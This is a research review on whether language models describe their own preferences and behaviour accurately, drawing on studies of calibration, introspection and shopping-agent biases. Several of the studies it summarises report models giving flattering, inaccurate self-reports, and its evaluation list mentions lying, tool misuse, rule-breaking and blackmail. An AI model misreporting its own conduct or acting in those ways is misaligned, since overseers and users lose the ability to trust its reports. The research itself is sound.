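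The difference between humans and AIs is large, and all 21 models show it. But a model could expect AIs to reason further than people without having an opinion of itself, because that is a common belief about computers. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports the same belief among 72 students who played a three-player version of the game for money. Their guesses averaged 29 against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Both chatbots, now very old versions, had picked 50. The students' expectations were badly wrong, but this cost them no money because any guess below 50 would have beaten two opponents who both chose 50.

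The students' results suggest that the models were not underestimating people. Two thirds of the students' average of 29 is about 19, so a guess of 20 against humans is close to the best possible. If anything, many models overestimated other AIs. Across all 28 models, the average guess against "other AI models" was about 8.6, and two thirds of that is about 5.8. In a game among these models, a guess of 5 would have beaten the many models that guessed 0.

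### Do models rank themselves above other AIs?

Kim acknowledges that the gap between humans and AIs could reflect a general stereotype. The claim that models put themselves at the top therefore depends on the further drop in guesses from "other AI models" to "AI models like you". The median drop is zero. The mean drop, calculated from each model's median guesses, is 1.15 points and comes entirely from nine models (Kim's text counts eight, but the detailed results show nine). The other twelve had a median guess of 0 in both conditions and could go no lower.

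The means of the raw guesses give Kim more support. Twenty of the 21 models had a lower mean guess against AIs like themselves, a pattern too consistent to be likely due to chance. The difference averaged about 1.7 points across the group. The exception was o1, which guessed 0 every time in both conditions.

However, Kim's classification partly creates the pattern. To count among the 21, a model had to guess at least as low against AIs like itself as against other AIs. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite both guessed significantly lower against other AIs than against humans, but Kim excluded them because their median guesses rose again when the opponents were "like you". If we include them, the mean drop in median guesses between other AIs and AIs "like you" shrinks from 1.15 to about 0.5 points and is no longer statistically significant in a t-test like Kim's.

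The remaining difference could arise because a model places itself with the majority of AIs, which is a simpler explanation than that it places itself above them. Suppose a model expects nine in ten other AIs to guess 0 and the tenth to guess 50. The average would be 5, so the model should guess about 3. If it then learns that all its opponents are like itself, and it expects such models to guess 0, it should guess 0 too. "Other AI models" could also include old and weak systems, and a recent model would be right to expect less of them.

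Some students may have guessed 0 partly because they expected the chatbots to cooperate. Those who guessed 0 against the chatbots mentioned the chatbots' tendency to cooperate as well as their reasoning ability.

Changing the target from two thirds of the average to six fifths could show whether models are reasoning about their opponents or have just learned to associate AI players with 0. The same step-by-step reasoning would then lead to 100, but a model that had only learned the association would still guess low.

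None of this shows whether a model's own preferences are ordered. The prompt sets the goal of winning, and the model's guess depends on what it expects the others to do, so a player with cyclic preferences could play the game perfectly.

Scores on such games do not settle the matter either. In the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, most models rated themselves as more rational than people but scored lower than people on a set of games that included this one. But the scoring rewards play close to the equilibrium, so a model loses points for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, which many people would not call irrational.

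### Acting sensibly on a wrong belief

A model's opinion of itself is easier to check when it is a number that can be compared with a known result. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most gave higher probabilities to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't, so their estimates contained some information. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling these tasks apart, although more capable Claude models were.

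The researchers then offered the models contracts to write code. Each contract paid 1 dollar for a correct program and cost 1 dollar for an incorrect one. A model saw nine contracts in a row, along with the results of those it had accepted. Half of the contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved, and half from 193 that every model had failed. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that predicted its successes perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

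For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. It nearly always accepted contracts above a certain probability and declined those below it. Barkan and colleagues conclude that all the models were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated.

The models' estimates of their chances of success were too high. Suppose a model earns $1 when it succeeds at a contract and loses $1 when it fails. If it puts its chance of success at 80% on every contract, it is rational for it to accept them all, because it expects to earn 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60 on each. But if it actually succeeds half the time, it earns nothing on average.

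GPT-4.1 remained highly overconfident through all nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of them, the ideal rate, and its profits rose. Yet its stated probabilities had fallen only a little. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to strong risk aversion. The model may also have been following the prompt, which told it to decline any contract it was not confident about, or its failures may have affected its decisions in a way its stated probabilities did not capture.

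The evidence of rationality is weaker than it first appears. To work out each model's utility function, Barkan and colleagues used the fact that a rational agent is indifferent at its cut-off. If the cut-off is p, then

p × (utility gained by winning 1 dollar) = (1 − p) × (utility lost by losing 1 dollar)

With a cut-off of 0.7, losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as winning one. The researchers note that every utility function they derived rises with wealth, as a rational agent's should, but the equation guarantees this. Once we assume that a first dollar is worth having, any cut-off between 0 and 1 makes every other dollar worth having too.

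The only real evidence is how closely the decisions fit the cut-offs, and the format made a close fit likely. The model gave its probability and then its decision in the same reply. After writing "90%", a model will probably write "YES", even if the number reflects nothing that would otherwise have guided its choice.

Working on a task did not reliably correct the overconfidence. In a third experiment, models tried to fix problems in existing software over as many as 70 steps, and estimated their chance of success after each step. All ten configurations were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reasoned before answering were no better than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may be better calibrated.

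### Asking for beliefs and decisions separately

The group that used models' decisions to infer how heavily the models weigh medical errors has also tested whether those decisions match the models' stated beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked for the probability of an illness in one conversation and for a diagnosis in another, so the model could not see its estimate before deciding. They used the same four model configurations as before, on four sets of medical cases.

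If a stated probability reflects all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, the model's decision whether to diagnose the patient should not help predict illness any further. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of being ill. If half of those it diagnoses turn out to be ill, but only a fifth of the others do, its decisions contain information that its stated probability left out.

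This happened in all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset, according to the researchers' statistical test. They then measured how much adding the model's decision to its stated probability improved predictions of who was ill. It reduced error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the other three configurations. The improvement was clear in only eight of the 16 combinations, and in one the predictions became slightly worse. So the models' decisions seem to contain some information that their stated probabilities lack, but often not much.

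Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices moved in the right direction as their stated probabilities rose. For example, a model should diagnose an illness more often in patients it says are more likely to have it. The choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with either movement in the right direction or no change, and in one the choices moved the wrong way. The test is lenient because the researchers gave each kind of mistake whatever weight made the choices fit best.

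A model's beliefs can guide its decisions and still contradict each other. Suppose a model estimates that half of a group of patients are over 50, that 30% of those over 50 are ill, and that 10% of the rest are. Its estimate of illness in the whole group should then be 20%. The models' estimates departed from this rule by much more than those of a simple statistical model, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily give consistent estimates.

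The two studies agree that stated probabilities help to predict what a model will do. They differ on how much, probably in large part because only Barkan and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in the same reply. Neither study supports trusting a model's probabilities just because its actions fit them. A contractor that is sure of success and accepts every contract is acting consistently, but it would still lose money on difficult work.

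### A direct test of self-reported transitivity

A model can also be right or wrong about whether its preferences are transitive. Searches of the preprint literature up to late 2026 found no study that scores models' answers to this question against the cycles measured in their preferences.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) has the closest design, though it concerns altruism. It compares how altruistic 24 models claimed to be on a questionnaire with how often they made altruistic choices. On average, the models scored 77.5% on the questionnaire and chose altruistically 65.6% of the time. For 18 of them, the questionnaire score was at least five percentage points higher. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, at 89% and 56%. But the two measures are not on the same scale, and a set of easier choices could have closed the gap. It would be more informative to know whether the models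 that claimed the most altruism also showed the most.

A study of transitivity would need models that differ in how often their choices form cycles. The portfolio choices that Buchanan and Foster used would not work well, because nearly every model scored close to the maximum. Wang and colleagues found more variation when 20 models chose between questions from Quora, and more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Some of that variation came from position bias. When they excluded the six most biased models, the rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer significant. Researchers would therefore have to measure cycles separately for each presentation order.

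The options should be close in value, and the researcher would need many answers to confirm any cycle. If a model picks A over B 60% of the time, the researcher needs about 150 answers for an 80% chance of showing that A is the majority choice, and a cycle requires three such majorities.

The question also has to define consistency, including how strongly a model must favour one option to count as preferring it. Wasson and colleagues say every such test needs this standard. If a model uses several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues suggest, it could truthfully say that each of its answers follows a consistent ranking, even if the answers together form a cycle. A vague question such as "Are you consistent?" could refer to the answers individually or together.

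Asking "Are your preferences transitive?" would encourage a model to give the textbook answer. It would be better to show the model three options (a triad) and ask whether its own majority choices among them form a cycle. If only 2% of a model's triads were cyclic, always answering "no" would be right 98% of the time, even if the model had no information about its own choices. The researcher should use equal numbers of cyclic and transitive triads, so that always giving the same answer would score 50%. Half of the questions should ask whether the choices are consistent and half whether they contradict each other, to detect a model that simply agrees with whatever it is asked.

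A score above 50% would still not prove self-knowledge, because some triads may produce cycles in many models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models described their own behaviour no more accurately than they described AI agents in general. The researcher should also ask each model about other models, and check whether its answers about itself predict its own cycles better than its answers about other models do.

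Training would provide a stronger test. A researcher could train one copy of a model on choices that contain many cycles and another on choices that follow a single ranking, with no text about the model itself in either set. After confirming that training had changed the copies' choices, the researcher would ask both whether they choose consistently. If the first copy became more likely to report cycles, its self-description would depend at least partly on how it chooses. If both still reported being consistent, those reports would have to come from something other than their choices.

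## How accurately models describe their own choices

Researchers have compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour on many traits other than transitivity. The results seem to conflict, but the studies tested different things, and only some could distinguish self-knowledge from a good guess. GPT-4o could report roughly how much weight it gave to features such as ceiling height when choosing between flats, while newer models could not identify the exam subjects in which they were most likely to abandon a correct answer.

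A model's answer about its own behaviour counts as self-knowledge only if it predicts that behaviour better than two substitutes: the model's answer to the same question about AI assistants in general, and other models' answers about themselves. Accuracy alone is not enough, because the answer may be true of most assistants. For example, if most assistants give in to insistent users more often on law questions than on arithmetic, someone who had never used a particular model could correctly predict that it does too.

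### Nine kinds of behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves*, a September 2026 study by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, makes both comparisons. It covers nine models, three of which (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) ran both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 entries. The nine evaluations measure exam accuracy, demographic bias, giving in to pushback, picking a wrong answer that earns more points, lying under pressure, misusing tools under pressure, breaking an airline's rules for a customer, passing that customer to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail.

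Each evaluation measures how often each model shows a behavior under each of several conditions. In the pushback evaluation, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer when the user insists that another option is right. Separately, the researchers described this situation to the model and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.

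They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates across conditions. This score reflects how well a model predicts which conditions make it more likely to give in, not how well it predicts its overall rate of giving in. A model that predicts the same rate everywhere scores zero, as Llama 3.3 70B did by predicting 0% for every subject.

The table gives the average correlations with a model's behaviour across all the evaluations.

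| Source of the prediction | Description of the situation only | Exact test questions shown |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself (averaged) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Models' answers were more accurate when they saw the exact questions, but not when they were asked about themselves, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is well within the margin of error. The other models' average measured behaviour predicted a given model's behaviour better than any model's answers did, with a correlation of 0.53.

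The 0.35 figure makes self-knowledge look worse than it is, because averaging many models' answers cancels some of their individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar also ran a fairer test, comparing one model's answers with one model's behaviour at a time. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. Their preliminary data had shown a larger advantage for models' answers about themselves on tool misuse and exam accuracy, but it disappeared in the final data.

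A model's own record was no more useful to it than to other models. Given its measured rates from other conditions, a model scored 0.19 at predicting the remaining rates. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 with the same records. The six smaller models also read one another's records, and on average they did no better with their own.

### How much there was to know

Measurement noise limits how high any of these correlations can be. In the pushback evaluation, each subject had only 20 questions, so a model with a true rate of 30% could easily record 20% or 40%. Even someone who knew every true rate would not predict the recorded rates perfectly.

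Blandfort and Pawar use "noise ceiling" to mean the highest correlation that could be expected between a perfect prediction and the noisy recorded rates. They estimated it by simulating the whole measurement twice from the recorded rates, correlating the two sets of simulated rates, and repeating this many times. The ceiling is the square root of the average correlation, because both simulated sets contain noise while a perfect prediction contains none. If the average correlation is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a prediction with a correlation of 0.24 reaches 30% of the ceiling. When the models were shown the exact questions, their predictions about themselves typically reached 27% of the ceiling. The researchers excluded cases where the ceiling was below about 0.71, so noise alone can't explain the low scores.

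Testing a model's self-knowledge also requires that its results differ from other models' results. If every model does badly in the same subjects, a model can predict its own exam results from general knowledge, and self-knowledge can add almost nothing. The researchers estimated the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between that model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. With r at 0.6 and c at 0.8, the share is 44%.

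The estimated share was about 4% for exam accuracy and 10% for picking wrong answers that earn more points, but about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. Failing to beat the generic question on exam accuracy is therefore almost no evidence of poor self-knowledge, since even perfect self-knowledge would barely show in the results. The same failure on the airline's rules should be much stronger evidence, but that evaluation's correlations are very rough because it had only seven conditions in the final data and the models saw just the opening of a long interaction.

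The demographic bias evaluation is probably the best single test, because about 76% of the reliable variation was specific to the model, there were 33 conditions, and the models could see everything that defined each one. When models predicted their behaviour from a description, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was −0.11. When they saw the exact questions, it was 0.26, whether they were asked about themselves or about AI agents in general.

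When models could see the exact questions, their predictions about bias still had a correlation of 0.15 with their own behaviour after the researchers accounted for the behaviour of the other models. This is a small sign of self-knowledge, but a model could also achieve this correlation just by reading the questions carefully.

The frontier models' descriptions of themselves were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models'. The estimated difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement with scale remains possible.

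### The flattering bias

Models did reliably predict less harmful behavior from themselves than from AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the gap was typically 15 percentage points, or 9 points when the models saw the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models rated themselves higher than agents in general, so they weren't simply giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them.

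Not all of the 0.15 is an error in the self-description. In the evaluation of wrong answers that earn more points, the models' predictions for themselves were only 0.02 too low on average, while their predictions for agents in general were 0.31 too high. In the tool misuse evaluation, both were far too low, by 0.42 and 0.35. Over all nine evaluations, the typical size of the error was about the same for the two questions (0.25 and 0.27). Asking about agents in general thus removes much of the bias toward flattering answers, but it doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

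When six models answered the same test items about themselves and about agents in general, they gave exactly zero for themselves and a higher number for agents in general in 27% of cases. The reverse happened in 3% of cases. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models answer "would you" with a statement of policy and the generic question with an estimate of frequency. "I would not abandon a correct answer" can accurately describe the standard a model aims for and still be a bad forecast of what it does. "I choose consistently" can also be read as either a standard or a forecast.

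### Weights learned from examples

The best evidence that models can describe how they choose comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues' *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character's options varied on a fixed set of five attributes, and the character gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

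Suppose Macbeth's weight is 50 for ceiling height, −80 for floor area and 0 for everything else. On a scale from 0 to 1, flat A scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.7 for floor area, and flat B scores 0.4 and 0.2. The sums are:

- flat A: 50 × 0.9 − 80 × 0.7 = −11
- flat B: 50 × 0.4 − 80 × 0.2 = 4

Macbeth therefore takes flat B. The models saw 50 such choices for each character but never saw the weights.

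The researchers then had the trained models make 50 new choices for each character, and used statistics to estimate the weights implied by those choices. They asked the models to report their weights in separate conversations, so the models couldn't see their choices and infer the weights from them.

| Correlation with the weights implied by the trained model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
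| Weights set by the researchers | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights reported by the model before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights reported after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights reported after further training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The second row is the control, an untrained model. It could draw on the fact that most people like high ceilings, but this barely helped because the preference weights were random. The trained models' accuracy must have come from what they learned from the examples.

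For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The models hadn't seen the correct weights for the characters they were tested on, so they had become better at reporting in general.

These correlations are high for this field, but they still allow many errors. If the weights followed bell curves centred on zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that a model was right roughly 68% of the time about whether a character wanted more or less of an attribute, and a correlation of 0.74 would raise that to roughly 77%. Some of the errors may be due to noise, because the researchers estimated five weights from only 50 choices.

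Training in reporting also helped when the models chose for 100 new characters, whose preferences they had to imagine. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense could guide both the choices and the reports, so another model's guesses might have been just as accurate. The training may also have taught the models to express common sense as numbers between −100 and 100.

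The experiment also concerns characters' preferences, not the assistant's own. A model that has learned from examples what Macbeth likes may report it as it would any other fact about Macbeth. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, and they acknowledge that training on choices could have taught the models to give the right reports as a side effect.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) counts a self-report as introspection only if the model has access to information that outsiders lack and monitors the process that produces its decision. The model couldn't have worked out the random weights from common sense, but it might be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences instead of observing how it chooses. A user who wants an accurate answer may not care about the difference, as long as the stored fact stays up to date.

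A model's description of its own behaviour can go out of date. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour to predict how far their answers depended on whether "yes" or "no" endorsed something. All four became much better at predicting this on new topics, but the training also changed how they behaved. The trained Qwen 2.5 72B described its old behaviour (a correlation of 0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). Llama 3.3 70B, which changed the most, described its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74), although Blandfort and Pawar write that it partly described its former self. The improvement did not carry over broadly to the nine evaluations.

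### Evidence of introspection

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It predicted its behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's behaviour. This suggests that the first model used information that its behaviour alone does not reveal.

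A simpler explanation for a model's advantage in predicting itself is that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a study that found no advantage beyond what this similarity would produce. It argues that models model themselves better than they model others because they have access to the concepts they have learned, but that these experiments do not show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

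Models can also predict a single answer more easily than they can describe a general tendency. A model asked how it would answer a certain prompt can begin to work out the answer and report part of it. It can't do this when asked how often it would make a certain choice across hundreds of situations, because working through any one situation doesn't reveal the rate. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this as one reason training helped their models only narrowly. Preference cycles pose the same problem because they only appear across several choices.

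Models' explanations of particular answers have done better than their descriptions of general tendencies. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, even when those came from stronger models. The advantage held for Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, so it did not come only from access to written reasoning. But similarity could again explain part of it, because the other explanations all came from different model families. Comparing a model's explanations with those from a close relative would be a harder test.

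Other apparent introspection has turned out to be inference from public evidence. A model can often identify its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites evidence that its answer follows the sentence's style rather than the actual setting, so any reader could make the same guess. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that special access to internal states is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

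Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters over 100 conversations each. At every turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They also trained probes to measure the corresponding states in the model's internal activations. The ratings were weakly related to the probes' readings before the question and more strongly related to those just after it. A question about the length of the previous response moved the readings as far as a question about feelings did.

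When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the ratings usually moved the expected way, so they depended partly on internal states. But the rating followed the matching probe more closely than any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A model's "7 out of 10 for focus" may therefore depend on something inside the model without measuring its focus. These models are small, and no one has shown the same result for questions about preferences.

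*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's decision and its report about that decision share an internal computation. This would help researchers tell whether the report describes how the model chooses or just happens to match its behavior, without having to judge the report by its wording.

### Questionnaires about character and habits

Several larger studies have asked models to describe themselves in broad terms. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items on five traits, covering habits that matter for assistants, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. This rules out a common explanation for poor results, that personality tests written for people don't suit language models. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Human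 raters then judged samples of the models' ordinary responses on the same traits.

Models gave nearly the same answers each time, and their answers to items about the same trait agreed closely. But the average correlation between a model's self-rating and the human ratings was only 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Even with the noise in the human ratings, the correlation could have reached 0.55 to 0.78.

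Human ratings were most reliable for caution, yet their correlation with the models' self-ratings on that trait was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but with only 25 models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70.

This questionnaire tests a different kind of self-knowledge from the nine evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model knows in which situations it is more likely to do something, while Contreras tested whether models that claim more of a trait than other models show more of it. A model could know its own habits well and still fail Contreras's test because it doesn't know what the other 24 models are like.

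In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking about specific habits. They recorded models working on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user, and had another model label the recorded behaviour on 23 habits, such as when the models ask questions or how they respond to a correction. The researchers then asked 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about each habit, ten times per question, and told them to report what they usually do, not what an ideal assistant should do.

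| Behaviour | Share of answers that claimed it | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifies its conclusions | 100% | 31.3% |
| Explains conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100% | 42.8% |
| Explicitly admits its own mistakes | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Shows no check of its first result | 75.7% | 59.6% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. A model that admits its mistakes 40% of the time, more often than it does anything else, would be right to choose admission as its usual behaviour every time. But all 14 models chose explicit admission as their usual behaviour (one of them in a tie), and it was the most common observed behaviour for only one. The models' answers were sometimes unflattering, as the last row shows, and the researchers warn that their data do not establish a general bias towards desirable answers.

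On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour for 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random choices. The same answers matched the other models' behaviour 48.7% of the time, so most of what the models got right was true of assistants in general.

Results varied across models. Claude Opus 5's answers matched its own behaviour on 56.5% of the habits and other models' behaviour on only 31.8%. This could be self-knowledge, or Opus 5 may behave more like the ideal assistant that models tend to describe, so that generic answers fit it unusually well. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to check whether other models' self-descriptions fit Opus 5 as well as its own does.

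*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice that 25 models claimed to give with the advice they gave. All of them rated themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option in more than half of the scenarios. The researchers used only scenarios on which people disagreed, so that a model could not simply pick the obviously right answer. However, the midpoint of the scale does not correspond to any particular rate of impulsive advice, and less tempting impulsive options would have lowered the rate. The self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice, which is stronger evidence against trusting them.

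### Principles and concrete choices

*Alignment Revisited*, by Zhuojun Gu and colleagues, compares models' stated and revealed preferences using 23 general questions, each with several concrete versions. If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but follows it in only half the concrete cases, its deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models.

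Many of these deviations are not false self-reports. For example, one general question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the concrete version, the model plays Peter, who must choose between two women. A model could believe that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose the richer woman.

Another general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. In the concrete version, the model must complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he". It can't give a neutral answer, and Mahajan and colleagues found that allowing neutral answers can greatly change the gap between stated and revealed preferences. A more convincing test would measure how often a model chooses each pronoun for nurses and engineers over many sentences, and compare the results with the model's own estimates.

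### Why some reports are accurate

The weights in *Self-Interpretability* were random, so the models could not infer them from general knowledge, and the models had just learned them from thousands of examples. Questions such as how much Macbeth values ceiling height also had no flattering answer. When models describe their usual honesty or caution, however, they can draw on plenty of text about how assistants behave, and a flattering answer is always available. Ordinary training also doesn't specifically reward them for knowing how they differ from other assistants.

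Models may describe a preference accurately because it was recently trained, more than because it is narrow. Plunkett and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models by example to seek or avoid risk, and the models then accurately described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse. Attitude to risk is a broad tendency, and being risk-seeking is not obviously flattering. To test whether models describe unflattering preferences less accurately, researchers could repeat the Macbeth experiment with preferences that might reflect badly on a model, such as giving weight to a job applicant's age. If the reports became less accurate while the choices matched the preferences just as closely, a bias toward flattering self-descriptions would be a likely cause.

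A model's general claim to be rational is weak evidence by these standards. The claim is broad and flattering, and nearly any assistant might make it, so we can't use it to tell a model with few preference cycles from one with many. It may still be true. Recent models produce few cycles when they compare very different outcomes, so a model that claims to be consistent in such comparisons is probably right, but we could have predicted that without asking it.

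Researchers could learn more by asking a model how it trades one thing against another in a particular kind of choice. A fixed trade-off between price and travel time, for example, would rule out cycles among flights. If the model reports that an hour of travel matters as much as 40 dollars, it should pay 70 dollars more for an otherwise identical flight that is two hours shorter, but not 90. A researcher can test this with many pairs of flights, in both orders and several wordings, and can also ask other models to guess the figure. If the model's own figure predicts its choices better than their guesses do, its self-report gives the researcher information about that particular model.

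## What goes wrong when a self-report is taken at face value

If a shopping assistant tells a user that it compares products on their merits and picks the best value, the user may believe it and let it buy things unsupervised. A developer who believes a model's account of its own conduct may skip a test, and a company may change how it treats a model based on the model's stated preferences.

### Letting an agent do the shopping

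*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 17 models shop in a simulated online store. In each trial, the model had two product pages open in separate tabs and put one product in the cart. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it viewed that product first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely. When the two products had the same rating, 13 of the 17 models showed a clear order effect, and 12 of those favoured the product they viewed second.

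The order of the products matters little to the user if they are equally good. GPT-4.1 Nano's tendency to choose the first product is more costly because ratings and prices had almost no effect on its choices, so its user would pay whatever that product cost.

Thirty people who chose between the same pairs showed an order effect of only 4 points, and Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models are far more biased than people. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because opposite habits cancel out in an average over 30 people, whereas repeated trials of one model are more like asking a single shopper many times.

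A seller can profit from these effects. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a page of eight products in two rows of four and shuffled the products between trials. All three models favoured the top row, but they differed in which column they favoured most. The researchers then modelled a product's chance of being bought as e^score divided by the sum of e^score for all eight products, and estimated how much each position, label and price change affected the score.

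Suppose eight desk lamps from different makers sell for $20 each, and Claude Sonnet 4 finds them equally attractive. One seller, who pays $15 per lamp, has a lamp at the bottom right, where its score is 0. The seller buys a sponsored place in the top row, second from the left. The new position raises the score by an estimated 1.781, and the "sponsored" label, which made the models less likely to choose a product, lowers it by an estimated 0.135. Raising the price to $26 would lower the score by another 1.623 × ln(26/20), or 0.426.

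| Position | Price | Sales per 1,000 orders | Profit before advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom right | $20 | 45 | $225 |
| Top row, sponsored | $20 | 244 | $1,220 |
| Top row, sponsored | $26 | 174 | $1,914 |

The seller sells almost four times as many lamps at a 30% higher price, and makes more money if the sponsored place costs less than about $1,690 per 1,000 orders. Each of the 174 buyers pays $6 more than an equally good lamp would have cost. Allouah and colleagues had the models explain every choice, but no single explanation could reveal the effect of position, because it appears only when someone shuffles the page many times. Telling the models to ignore position did not remove the effect.

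The effect is smaller when products are easy to compare. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered models two products with the same rating and similar specifications, and raised the price of one until the models chose it only half the time. For the models whose choices depended strongly on price, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, compared with 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for two small models that largely ignored price. So the lamp seller's gain depends on the lamps differing in ways that make their prices hard to compare.

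Sellers can also get a higher price by changing how they describe a product. GPT-4o would accept a price about 13% higher for headphones described as a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers. That may be reasonable, since popularity is some evidence of quality. But it would accept a price 22% higher for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for headphones that "1 out of 10 buyers returns". These descriptions state the same fact, so no preference about headphones could justify paying more for one. Llama 3.3 70B would pay nothing extra for the positive wording.

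Newer models are still easy to influence. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a simulated grocery shop. They balanced the design so that the models would choose the target product 50% of the time without any influence.

| Influence | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
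|---|---|---|
| The shop preselects the product | 92% | 86% |
| The shop says other shoppers preferred it | 96% | 98% |

With reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84% without it. But reasoning made GPT-5.4 mini more likely to follow other shoppers, which it did 99% of the time, up from 91%. A user therefore can't assume that reasoning makes a model harder to steer.

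Adding a product that is clearly worse than one of two others can also draw choices towards the one it resembles. Halimeh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kevin Bösch that found this decoy effect in shopping agents. The lamp seller could try it by listing a dimmer version of the same lamp at the same price.

The stakes are higher if a clinic asks a model which waiting patient a nurse should see first. The clinic can't tell from the shopping results how much the order of its list would matter, and Cherep and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other areas. To find out, the clinic would have to shuffle its own list and check whether the model still picks the same patient.

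### Has anyone run a money pump?

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have run a money pump on a deployed agent. Buchanan and Foster warn that a trader could extract wealth from the user of a model whose choices form a cycle, but they did not test this, and cycles were rare in their data. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) had models choose between resources in a card game, looked for cycles, and asked the models whether they wanted to remove the cycles, but it involved no trades.

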